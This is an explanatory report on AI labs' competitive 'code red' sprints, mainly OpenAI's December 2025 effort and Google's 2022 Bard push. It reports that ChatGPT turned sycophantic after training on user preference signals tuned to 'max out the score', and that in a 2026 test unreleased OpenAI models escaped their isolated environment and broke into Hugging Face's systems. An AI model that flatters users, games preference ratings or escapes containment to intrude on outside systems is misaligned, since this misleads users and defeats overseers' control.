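# How frontier AI labs reorganise in response to rival model releases

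## What a competitive sprint is

A competitive sprint is a temporary effort in which a company's leaders move staff and computing power onto one goal because a rival has made worrying progress. Frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, have run several since late 2022, and the best-known name for them is "code red". Google declared one after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared one in December 2025 after Google released its Gemini 3 model. By then, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so changes OpenAI made during a hurried month could affect a great many people.

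In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described a code red as "this focusing effort on one particular topic", in which leaders explicitly tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. His description doesn't mention rivals. OpenAI also has lower levels of alarm, yellow and orange, and had earlier declared a code orange over the quality of ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. A code red is a competitive sprint only if a rival's progress prompted it, and a company can run a competitive sprint under another name or without naming it at all.

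### The parts of a sprint

A full sprint has seven parts. OpenAI's code red of December 2025, which reporters covered in unusual detail, offers an example of each.

1. A trigger, meaning the rival release or market change that leaders give as their reason. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier. There is seldom only one candidate: Search Engine Land also pointed to the growth of Gemini's monthly users, from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, and to the business customers that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was winning.
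2. A declaration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees on December 1, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*.
3. A list of paused work. Altman's covered advertising, a personal assistant named Pulse, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) for health and shopping. This part costs real money. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, point out that OpenAI had been counting on advertising and shopping for revenue.
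4. Temporary transfers of people and computing power. Search Engine Land mentions team reassignments. Press accounts otherwise speak of "resources", with no headcount and no figure for computing power.
5. Closer supervision, in this case daily calls.
6. A release. OpenAI put out its GPT-5.2 model in mid-December and a new image generator on December 16.
7. An exit condition: the date, release or result at which leaders declare the sprint over. OpenAI planned to finish in late January with a second big product update. That made eight weeks, longer than its earlier code reds because of the holidays.

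A competitive sprint differs from similar practices mainly in its list of paused work and its exit condition. One of these practices is the routine sprint used by software teams. In Scrum, a common way of organising programmers, a sprint is a fixed period of a month or less, often two weeks. The team picks tasks from a list, finishes what it can, reviews the result and starts the next sprint straight away. These sprints follow a regular schedule whatever rivals are doing, and nobody elsewhere in the company has to drop anything.

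A reorganisation changes reporting lines, team membership or the list of projects, with no plan to change them back. Google's 2023 merger of its DeepMind and Google Brain divisions under Demis Hassabis is an example. An outsider can often tell a reorganisation from a sprint only afterwards, by checking whether people went back to their old teams and whether the paused projects restarted. If leaders call a project's postponement temporary but never restart the project, the postponement amounts to a reorganisation.

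Releases that were coming anyway are the hardest to separate from a competitive sprint. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman's memo announcing the code red also promised staff a new reasoning model the following week. A model that close to release is nearly finished. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources and focus had helped the launch. Kahn and colleagues, who report those remarks, still describe GPT-5.2 as the first element of OpenAI's counterattack. That seems a fair description of the launch, but the model itself came mostly from decisions OpenAI had made before Gemini 3 was released.

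### What six to eight weeks can change

The way companies build these models explains why. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, comes first and takes longest. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Engineers fine-tune it on example answers, train it to prefer better answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Next, in a period called the testing window, the developer and sometimes outside evaluators test a finished or near-final version. The developer reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults in a document called a system card. Product work covers everything around the model: the app, its speed, its memory of past conversations and the tools it can use. In practice, these stages overlap a good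 deal.

Frontier labs rarely say how long each stage takes, but makers of open models sometimes do. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) timed the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Pre-training and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days: 9.5 on half the cluster, 35 on all of it, and roughly 2.5 for training on selected material and long documents. Post-training took nine days. It took an even smaller share of the training for another open model, described in *EngGPT2* (2026), using about 4,000 of some 250,000 hours of chip time, or 1.6%.

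A company could apparently build a whole model within an eight-week code red if it accepted a fairly small model and already knew how to make it. Ettinger and colleagues report a timeline of 56 days, exactly eight weeks, but say that it largely reflects applying their best recipe and leaves out research ideas that could have lengthened the schedule substantially.

Preparing to train a frontier model takes far longer than eight weeks, so a lab can't do it within a sprint. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in early 2025. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a talk by members of the team, quotes one of them as saying, "We started this project basically two years ago or so", and explaining that they had known a big new cluster was coming. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the same talk, describes some of the work that followed. OpenAI made "a number of very large de-risking runs",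 which are trial runs meant to expose problems early. No single cluster had enough computing power, so engineers had to spread the training over several, and they changed the software they had used for GPT-4 to do it.

Pre-training schedules can change, though. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, recalled in the talk that the expected finishing time on the team's status tracker kept moving, from something like two years to "something tangible", as engineers fixed faults. Extra engineers could therefore speed up a pre-training run that has already begun. A company can also move the start of a run. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.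 Amodei wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No rival prompted the delay, so it was not a competitive sprint. If anything it was the reverse, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown in AI development. But the delay does show that labs schedule these runs months ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is about the length of a code red.

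Post-training is much easier to influence on that timescale. At the pace that Ettinger and colleagues reported, six to eight weeks would hold four to six complete rounds of it. They also found that a further 21 days of reinforcement learning produced a better model from the same pre-trained base. Frontier models are bigger and their post-training is surely more elaborate, so the number of rounds shouldn't be assumed to carry over, but the finding that a few more weeks of post-training can improve a model probably does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A short sprint can therefore achieve more than it could have when nearly all the gains came from pre-training.

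Product work is easier still. Altman asked for ChatGPT to have better personalisation, more speed and reliability, and the ability to answer a wider range of questions, and a company can make progress on all of these with product work and post-training. But OpenAI's main weakness may have been in pre-training. Google credited Gemini 3's gains to pre-training as well as post-training, and Kahn and colleagues relay rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had failed to beat earlier models. If those rumours were right, the code red could improve ChatGPT but do little to fix pre-training.

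Testing is different because a sprint can make it worse. A model still runs with half its tests undone, so a lab that is short of time may be tempted to cut a week from testing. A sprint could equally make the tests more thorough if it brings in extra staff. Reliable testing before release is getting harder in any case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the main developments since the 2025 edition.

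### Facebook's lockdowns

Silicon Valley companies ran sprints of this kind well before the arrival of chatbots. In the summer of 2010, Facebook expected Google to launch a rival social network, which the press called Google Me. A source close to Facebook's plans told VentureBeat that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had declared a 60-day "lockdown", with the office open at weekends, a neon sign on his door, and teams reworking Photos, Groups and Events. The term dated from the company's early days, when Zuckerberg would reportedly pound the table and forbid anyone to leave until they had finished. A spokesman declined to discuss future plans, but Zuckerberg then confirmed the lockdown. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google Misses You*, engineers worked nights and weekends, officially to add features and update the design, though the work also strengthened Facebook against Google. Zuckerberg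 presented the results on stage that October. The live notes in Adweek's *Live Blogging Facebook's Lockdown Products Launch* mention Photos, Chat and a drive against spam. In *Facebook Announces Groups and Other Upcoming Features*, Jason (2010) wrote that the developers had spent 60 productive days "wrapping up projects", which suggests much of the work was under way before the lockdown began. Zuckerberg later said lockdowns had continued after the company went public, according to HotHardware's *Zuckerberg Still Orders Company Lockdowns At Facebook To Keep Employees On Task*.

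### How outsiders know about sprints

The public first learned of Facebook's lockdown from an anonymous tip, and the chief executive later confirmed it. Evidence about frontier labs similarly ranges from anonymous tips to statements by executives.

On-record interviews rank highest, because a named person with direct knowledge has to stand by the words. They include Chen's account of what employees are asked to do in a code red and Simo's remarks about GPT-5.2. Even these interviews may not be candid, since an executive launching a product has good reason to deny that the company rushed it. Simo's denial is persuasive mainly because it fits with Altman's memo, which promised the model for the following week. OpenAI could hardly have made that promise unless the model was almost ready.

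A quoted memo comes next. Its author wrote it at the time, for staff who would notice if the list of paused projects were wrong, so for that kind of detail it may well be more reliable than an interview. But the public sees only extracts, often at second hand. Goldman took the December memo from the technology site The Information, and Search Engine Land took it from The Wall Street Journal. Articles that draw on the same memo count as only one piece of evidence, and they can disagree about what it contained. Goldman attributes Altman's warning of "rough vibes" to a different memo, sent the week before the code red, while Kahn and colleagues, writing for the same magazine two weeks later, place it in the code red memo. This discrepancy makes it harder to work out how quickly OpenAI's leaders reacted to Gemini 3.

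Anonymous accounts rank lower because readers can't judge what the speaker saw or wanted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relies on one for its report that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. An unnamed employee told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused and free of panic, and that the code red was good "for us working on ChatGPT". It was no doubt good for that employee's group, which was gaining people and attention, but someone on the advertising project might have described it differently.

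The weakest evidence is inference from dates, in which an observer concludes that one lab's release caused another's because the two were a few weeks apart. When several labs release models every few months, almost any release will closely follow another lab's. Simo's account and Altman's memo, for example, both count against the idea that OpenAI put GPT-5.2 together in under a month as a reply to Gemini 3, which is what the dates alone suggest.

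None of the four kinds of evidence captures a sprint that nobody talks about. Altman's memo made news around the world in December 2025, but it was about two weeks before Chen told Bloomberg that OpenAI had done the same thing several times before. Kahn and colleagues mention earlier code reds over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. Any tally from public sources is therefore a minimum, and a poor basis for comparing companies. If two labs each run four sprints, but three leak at the first lab and only one at the second, the first will seem to sprint three times as often just because its staff talk to reporters more often.

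The known sprints are probably unrepresentative too. A companywide memo that halts a money-making project is more likely to leak than a quiet request to two teams. Executives also tend to talk more openly once they have something to show. Zuckerberg explained the lockdown at a product launch, and Simo explained the code red on a call to announce GPT-5.2. Fewer people volunteer to describe sprints that produced little. Counting from release dates would pick up some of the missing cases, but it would also include many releases that had nothing to do with a rival, and it would still miss any sprint that ended without a release.

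## OpenAI's code reds and the narrowing of its projects

When Altman declared the code red of December 2025, ChatGPT was still well ahead of its competitors and was the year's most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But the trend worried OpenAI's leaders. Kahn and colleagues cite estimates from SimilarWeb, a web analytics firm, that visits to ChatGPT fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, the second monthly fall of 2025. Visits to Gemini rose by 14.3% to 1.35 billion, still less than a quarter of ChatGPT's total. OpenAI may already have lost its lead among business customers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, though OpenAI disputes those figures and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

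Altman preferred to act early, although a company with that many users could have waited to see whether the dip lasted. A person briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman regards a new competitive threat as a kind of pandemic, which a company has to fight at once. OpenAI's finances also left little room for slower growth. According to Search Engine Land, internal forecasts showed that the company would need roughly $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

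### Two code oranges

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, gives the fullest account of the code red and describes two lower-level alarms earlier in the year. Low (2025) reprints the story in a blog post, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

In spring 2025 OpenAI declared a code orange because ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Some people had become delusional or manic during long conversations with it. No rival prompted that effort, but the code orange of October 2025 was much closer to a competitive sprint. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in August to a lukewarm reception, and a few weeks later Google released an image generator called Nano Banana, which briefly moved the Gemini app past ChatGPT to the top of the app store.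 OpenAI's executives responded by pushing staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

The October alarm makes it hard to measure how fast OpenAI reacted to Gemini 3. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, and Altman's memo followed 13 days later, on December 1. But by then OpenAI had already been on alert about ChatGPT's growth for at least a month. Altman was escalating an existing alarm, which is presumably quicker than starting one.

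### December 2025

Gemini 3 soon overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. On Monday, December 1, Altman told employees in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". A week later, Schechner and colleagues reported that, besides the paused work on advertising, agents and Pulse, Altman wanted a more prominent project, the video generator Sora, to stop for eight weeks.

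Some retellings went further. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* said that Altman had directed teams to pause the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outthink people at almost any task. The Journal's reporters had read the memo as suggesting only that OpenAI might have to pause that pursuit, and a company spokeswoman told them that popular products and AGI research didn't conflict.

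But their story describes a long-running dispute between two camps. Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had pressed for more resources for ChatGPT. Simo wanted the chatbot to be faster and more reliable, and users to discover its existing features before the company built new ones. Researchers preferred to work on the most advanced models, especially reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These do well on hard questions but are slow for everyday jobs such as drafting an email. In his memo, Altman asked for much of what Simo had already been seeking.

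The daily calls and temporary transfers began that week. Simo later spoke of "an increase in resources focused on ChatGPT in general". That could mean anything from a few dozen of the company's about 3,200 employees to a large part of the staff.

OpenAI kept looking beyond ChatGPT during the code red. On December 8, Altman told journalists at a lunch in New York that the company's real battle would be with Apple, over devices. OpenAI's hardware division was recruiting heavily from Apple. On December 9, Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said at a conference that the code red would force the company to focus, and promised "a really exciting series" of releases, Fortune (2025) reports. That same week, OpenAI took on a large new commitment, even though the sprint was meant to clear away side projects. It announced a partnership with Disney, which agreed to invest $1 billion and to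 let OpenAI use its characters.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 and ten days after the memo. Altman told CNBC that day that Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*. Ten days of extra effort can hardly explain that. Either the threat was smaller than it had looked on December 1, or Altman was understating the damage at a product launch. SimilarWeb's November figures, which show ChatGPT down by less than 3%, are consistent with little immediate damage.

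The new image generator followed on December 16. According to Windows Central, it made images four times faster than before and followed instructions more precisely. It was the release most clearly aimed at a specific Google product, Nano Banana, which had been drawing users to Gemini since August.

### Whether the sprint produced GPT-5.2

Simo's claim that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months has good support. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that outside companies had been testing the model for "several weeks". The testers included the legal AI company Harvey, the note-taking app Notion, the file-management company Box, Shopify and Zoom. If "several" means three, they had the model by November 20, two days after Gemini 3 came out and eleven days before the memo. These companies could contradict OpenAI if its statement were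 false, so the statement is stronger evidence than Simo's word alone.

Altman's memo also suggests this, since Goldman reports that he told staff the coming model already beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, also said that GPT-5.2's improvements extended to pre-training, which no lab could have redone in ten days.

The version that customers tested in November may have differed from the one that OpenAI released. OpenAI could have used the extra staff and computing power to do a last round of post-training, fix bugs, or have enough chips ready on launch day. Simo didn't say how the code red had helped.

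According to the Journal's text, as reprinted by Low, people familiar with the matter said that some employees asked to delay the release to improve the model, but executives overruled them.

This needn't contradict Simo's statement that the code red didn't set the date. OpenAI may have planned a December release long before Gemini 3 and then kept to it when some of the staff wanted more time. Gemini 3 may have made executives less willing to wait. The same story says they hoped GPT-5.2 would give the company new momentum, particularly among coding and business customers, and a delay does more harm when a rival is gaining. But managers at software companies often refuse employees' requests for more time, and it's hard to tell whether the code red made the difference without knowing how OpenAI handled such requests in calmer months. The story doesn't say how long a delay the employees wanted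 or what they hoped to fix. It describes their concern as being about quality and doesn't mention skipped safety tests.

So the sprint did not produce the model, but it may have brought the release forward or prevented a delay, by an unknown and probably short time.

### How GPT-5.2 was received

GPT-5.2 did well on benchmarks, though its lead over Gemini 3 depended on who had designed the test. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law, accounting and finance, the model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software development, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, almost five points above GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released less than a month before. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were closer in results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini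 3*, a newsletter article, gives the figures with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (tasks on which the model matched or beat an expert) | 70.9% | 53.3% | 59.6% | Kahn |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 62 | 62 | 60 | *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% | – | *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* |

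OpenAI's model led Gemini 3 by more than 17 points on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark, but tied with it on the independent coding index. The two tests measure different things, so the tie doesn't make the GDPval result wrong. But developers naturally improve their models on the tasks they choose to measure, so the independent scores are the better guide to whether OpenAI had caught up. Those scores suggest that it had matched Gemini 3 in coding and was slightly ahead in mathematics.

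Over the following weeks, people who used GPT-5.2 for writing complained that its prose was harder to read and less fluid than that of earlier models. Altman agreed with them at a meeting with developers on January 26, 2026. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). He said the company had knowingly put technical gains ahead of writing and had got the balance wrong. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, the model users were comparing it with.

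Altman's explanation suggests that the rush didn't cause the model's weak prose. A decision to favour coding and reasoning over prose shapes months of training, so OpenAI probably made it before December. The decision also runs against the purpose of the code red, which was to make ChatGPT more pleasant for ordinary users. If the sprint had shaped the model, better writing should have been one of the first results. The employees who asked for a delay might have used it to fix some of the prose, but nobody has reported that the writing was their reason for asking.

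### Steering ChatGPT by user signals

Altman's memo also told staff how to improve ChatGPT, and this may have been its riskiest part. His first priority was to make the models better through "better use of user signals", and he gave topping the LM Arena rankings as an example of what OpenAI should achieve. User signals are records of what people like, such as a click on a thumbs-up button or a choice between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. ChatGPT was collecting millions of such choices a day. Engineers can use them in post-training to make a model give more of the answers people prefer. OpenAI staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

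People often prefer answers that flatter them. The method had helped make GPT-4o, the model behind the spring code orange, both very popular and sycophantic. Early versions trained heavily this way were barely better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, but when OpenAI put one on LM Arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the effect on daily use was "a 'wow' bump". Another described training a model to copy users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons so it could "max out the score".

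According to the story that Low reprints, some employees had warned before the code red that relying too heavily on these signals in updates to GPT-4o could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results. The story doesn't report any objections to the December memo itself, but the memo called for more use of a method that staff had criticised and that had already caused one internal emergency. It also called for more personalisation, in which ChatGPT draws on past conversations and can mirror a user's tone. Some doctors suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental health problems.

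OpenAI had reasons to think it could do this safely. It says it had changed its training to stop giving user feedback too much weight, and that it balances that feedback against expert review and extensive testing. In October it had also cut by 65% the share of GPT-5's responses that broke its mental health guidelines. At the launch of GPT-5.2, Simo said the model was better on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance. These are the company's own measurements, and because GPT-5.2 was largely finished before the memo, they can't show what the renewed push on user signals did. Any effect would have appeared in later models.

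### How the code red ended

OpenAI seems never to have announced an end to the code red. It was meant to end with a January update, another model with better images, more speed and a better personality. Eight weeks after the memo was January 26, 2026, the day Altman apologised to developers for GPT-5.2's writing.

On February 6 he told employees in a Slack message that "an updated Chat model" was coming within days (Business Today, 2026). If that was the model he had promised for January, it was at least a week late. The company had meanwhile released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding product. By March, Simo was describing OpenAI as acting "as if" there were a code red, which implies that a formal code red was no longer in force. The December code red most likely lapsed some time in February, when the updated model was ready or nearly ready.

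In the same Slack message, Altman said that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again and that Codex had grown by about 50% in a single week, according to The Decoder, which cites CNBC. Neither figure is strong evidence that the code red worked. ChatGPT's growth could have come from the improvements made in December and January or from people returning to work and study in January, and there is no comparison case to separate the two. The code red wasn't meant to help Codex, which had just received a new model and a new desktop app.

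According to a later report, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The code red began only on December 1 and was unlikely to close a gap of up to 200 million users in a month, so the miss is weak evidence that it failed. But OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses.

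### From a pause to lasting cuts

OpenAI had accumulated many projects by then. In DT Next's *High-wire act*, two people describe a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", in which employees worked out how to build surprise products that Altman had announced on social media.

The first signs of lasting change came in early February 2026, about when the code red was due to end. *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which ten current and former employees described the company moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. According to TechBriefly (2026), which summarises the same report, OpenAI had denied or cut back resource requests from researchers working on anything other than language models. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E were short of resources, and the company had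 wound down several non-language projects during a broader reorganisation. Mark Chen replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research and that putting research into products improved the science by bringing feedback sooner.

Gülen's headline attributes these changes to the code red, but the summaries don't include the date each project closed. If OpenAI had begun withholding resources from the non-language projects before December, the code red would be another result of that policy.

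In March Simo made the policy explicit, warning staff against "side quests". CTech, an Israeli technology site, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report of her remarks as "We are very much acting as if it’s a code red", followed by "I don’t think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense." The second sentence has also circulated with the opposite meaning, as if Simo favoured declaring more codes. CTech's version is more plausible because it fits the sentence before it. Someone who wanted to declare a code red would not have needed to say "as if". Still, because the meaning depends on whether she said "don't", the remark is weak support for any larger claim about OpenAI's policy.

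If CTech's report is accurate, Simo was proposing to keep the urgency of a sprint without its end date. Staff who work "as if" in a code red have no set date for returning to their own projects, and the owners of a paused project can't tell whether it will resume or has been cancelled.

Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a TIME cover story, draws on two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and interviews with more than 20 executives, employees, investors, customers and competitors. By the time it appeared in August, OpenAI was winding down Sora, the Disney partnership and its Atlas web browser, according to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). OpenAI had moved resources to Codex, merged the product and computing teams of Codex and ChatGPT, and built Codex's ability to carry out tasks into a product called ChatGPT Work. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," Altman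 told Heath, naming both product direction and pre-training. His admission about pre-training gives some support to rumours from the previous December that OpenAI's large training runs had gone badly.

Reporting lines changed too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over most of the daily business, including revenue, product and marketing, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese article about the TIME story. According to a discussion in *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, Brockman runs all four arms of the company, including Codex, the enterprise business and the consumer side. He gained some of this power because Simo, Lightcap and other executives had left. OpenAI had now fully reorganised, changing its project list, its teams and its reporting lines.

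OpenAI may not have narrowed its work much. 爱范儿 points out that OpenAI had just admitted to spreading itself too thin, yet it was also investing in chips, data centres, a wearable device, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and might sell computing power to other firms. eWeek similarly concludes that OpenAI was cutting products but not its ambitions. Codex and ChatGPT need chips and data centres, so those are arguably not side projects, but robots and wearable devices are hard to describe as anything else. OpenAI had fewer separate apps and clearer priorities among them, but the company as a whole was probably doing as many different things as before.

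OpenAI reallocated resources again in the summer, though not in response to a rival release. During a cybersecurity test, its unreleased models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI froze or slowed some research, strengthened its monitoring, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. 爱范儿 suggests that this restraint could also be a competitive strategy, since it put pressure on Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, to slow down as well. That's possible, but the break-in was reason enough to pause, and OpenAI risked falling further behind competitors when it was already behind on revenue.

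### What caused the narrowing

Gemini 3 clearly helped cause the code red, since Altman compared OpenAI's next model with it in the memo. The lasting cuts are harder to trace to Google. By August, OpenAI was closing Sora, Atlas and the Disney partnership, but only Sora was among the five efforts that press reports list as paused in December. If the reorganisation had simply made the December pauses permanent, more of the paused efforts should be among the closures.

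OpenAI's main rival had also changed, from Google, against which it was defending its consumer chatbot in December, to Anthropic, which it was chasing by August. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had won over developers and businesses. TIME put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Brockman told Heath that OpenAI's models had always led on coding benchmarks, but that the company had paid too little attention to what developers need in practice, such as a tool that can resume an interrupted task or handle many files. OpenAI now put Codex first, and in July its business revenue passed its consumer revenue for the first time.

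OpenAI's earlier code red over DeepSeek, whose models alarmed American labs in early 2025, offers a rough comparison. OpenAI launched both the Sora app and the Atlas browser that autumn, so a code red alone doesn't lead it to close products. By spring 2026 the company had also missed sales targets, lost ground to Anthropic among the customers who pay most, and taken on enormous bills for computing power. Any of these could have led it to cut Sora, which used scarce chips and was never central to its business.

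The code red may still have made the cuts easier. Critics inside and outside OpenAI had long complained that Altman was reluctant to limit the company's projects, and in December he showed that he could stop popular ones by memo. Once Sora's team had lost eight weeks and some of its resources, closing Sora was a smaller step. This is a reasonable guess about how a sprint turns into a reorganisation, but the same events would have followed if Anthropic's growth alone had forced the cuts. Dates can rule out some explanations, as they do for GPT-5.2, but they can't show whether OpenAI would have kept Sora if Google had released Gemini 3 six months later.

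## Google from the 2022 code red to the 2026 DeepMind reorganisation

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, prompted a code red at Google, three years before Google's Gemini 3 prompted one at OpenAI. Within hours of the release, people were calling the chatbot a Google killer. Google's search engine brought in more than $160 billion that year, about 60% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, and people who could get answers from a chatbot might stop clicking on search advertisements. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks to New Year's Day, according to Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*.

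### The code red of December 2022

About three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported a code red at Google, citing internal memos and a recording of a meeting. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* relays its report that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had "upended" the work of several groups. Google had moved people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help build and release AI products, including image generators to compete with OpenAI's DALL-E. According to Li, in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, the transfers were due to last until a major company conference in May 2023, presumably Google's annual I/O event for developers.

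Pichai later told a Times podcast that he had never instituted a code red, though he had been "asking teams to move with urgency". His denial seems to concern the label. Google made the transfers in response to a rival's product and probably meant them to last until a conference, so it was running a competitive sprint whatever its managers called it. The groups that Pichai disrupted must have paused some work, but press accounts don't name the projects, and there is no known list like the one for OpenAI's 2025 code red.

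The transfers from trust and safety, where employees look for ways a product could hurt people, are hard to interpret. The products may have been safer if these employees joined the new teams to do the same job at an earlier stage. But if they joined to help meet deadlines, fewer people were left to check everything else.

Google gave its AI team a hundred days to build Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, told Wired that Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

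The first version of Bard ran on LaMDA, a fluent chatbot Google had built in 2021, so Hsiao's team didn't have to start from nothing. Kahn writes that Google had kept LaMDA from the public because its answers could be false, biased or disturbing, and because a chatbot offered few obvious places for advertisements. Google had solved neither problem by early 2023. That July, Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product on the Bard team, said that false answers were still far from solved and that this was why Bard had launched "as an experiment".

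The best-documented effect of the code red was to change how much error Google would accept in a public product. The sprint did not produce the underlying technology in 2022, nor did it in 2025. Krawczyk said Google had been waiting for a sign that people were ready for such a chatbot and began to see signs in the autumn of 2022. ChatGPT's popularity was surely the largest of them.

Pichai announced Bard on February 6, 2023. Bove (2023) reported that day in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that only selected "trusted testers" could use it at first and that a public release would follow within weeks. Google released it to the public in March. Even if the hundred days had started on the day ChatGPT launched, they would have run until March 10, so the release was roughly on schedule but the announcement was a month early. Google made the announcement just before Microsoft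 presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

### What Google shortened

Managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed", The Information reported later in 2023. Lawyers could review a new feature in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. The team had grown to several hundred people, and the pace startled some of them and invigorated others.

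A one-day legal review can still be careful, because a request in a large company may spend most of its time in a queue. A former employee told Kahn that the red tape needed to improve even an existing feature was "mind-boggling". Google could probably cut much of the waiting without reducing scrutiny. The faster preparation of features is more worrying, because waiting is unlikely to account for twelve of the thirteen weeks in a quarter. The team must also have spent less time building and testing, or released rougher features and fixed them afterwards. However, The Information's figures may describe the quickest cases, and they don't show how much testing a typical feature lost.

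The most specific complaint about safety came from contractors. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, which gave OpenAI a huge supply of conversations to learn from. To catch up, Google had workers from the outsourcing firm Appen rate Bard's answers for use in post-training. One rater told The Washington Post that they had as little as five minutes to judge detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the American Civil War. The contractors feared that hurried ratings would be wrong and would make Bard unsafe. Some filed a complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board, alleging that they had lost their jobs for speaking out about low pay and unreasonable deadlines.

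Google replied that the dispute was between Appen and its employees, and that the ratings were one of many kinds of data it used to train and test Bard. That is a fair point about how much the ratings mattered, but it doesn't address whether five minutes was enough. A rater with no time to check a claim will tend to reward answers that sound right, and a model trained on those ratings will get better at sounding right. The contractors had a grievance against their employer, but their account is still good evidence that Google's suppliers worked under time pressure. It is weaker evidence that the pressure made Bard less safe, because no one has traced a particular fault in Bard to their ratings.

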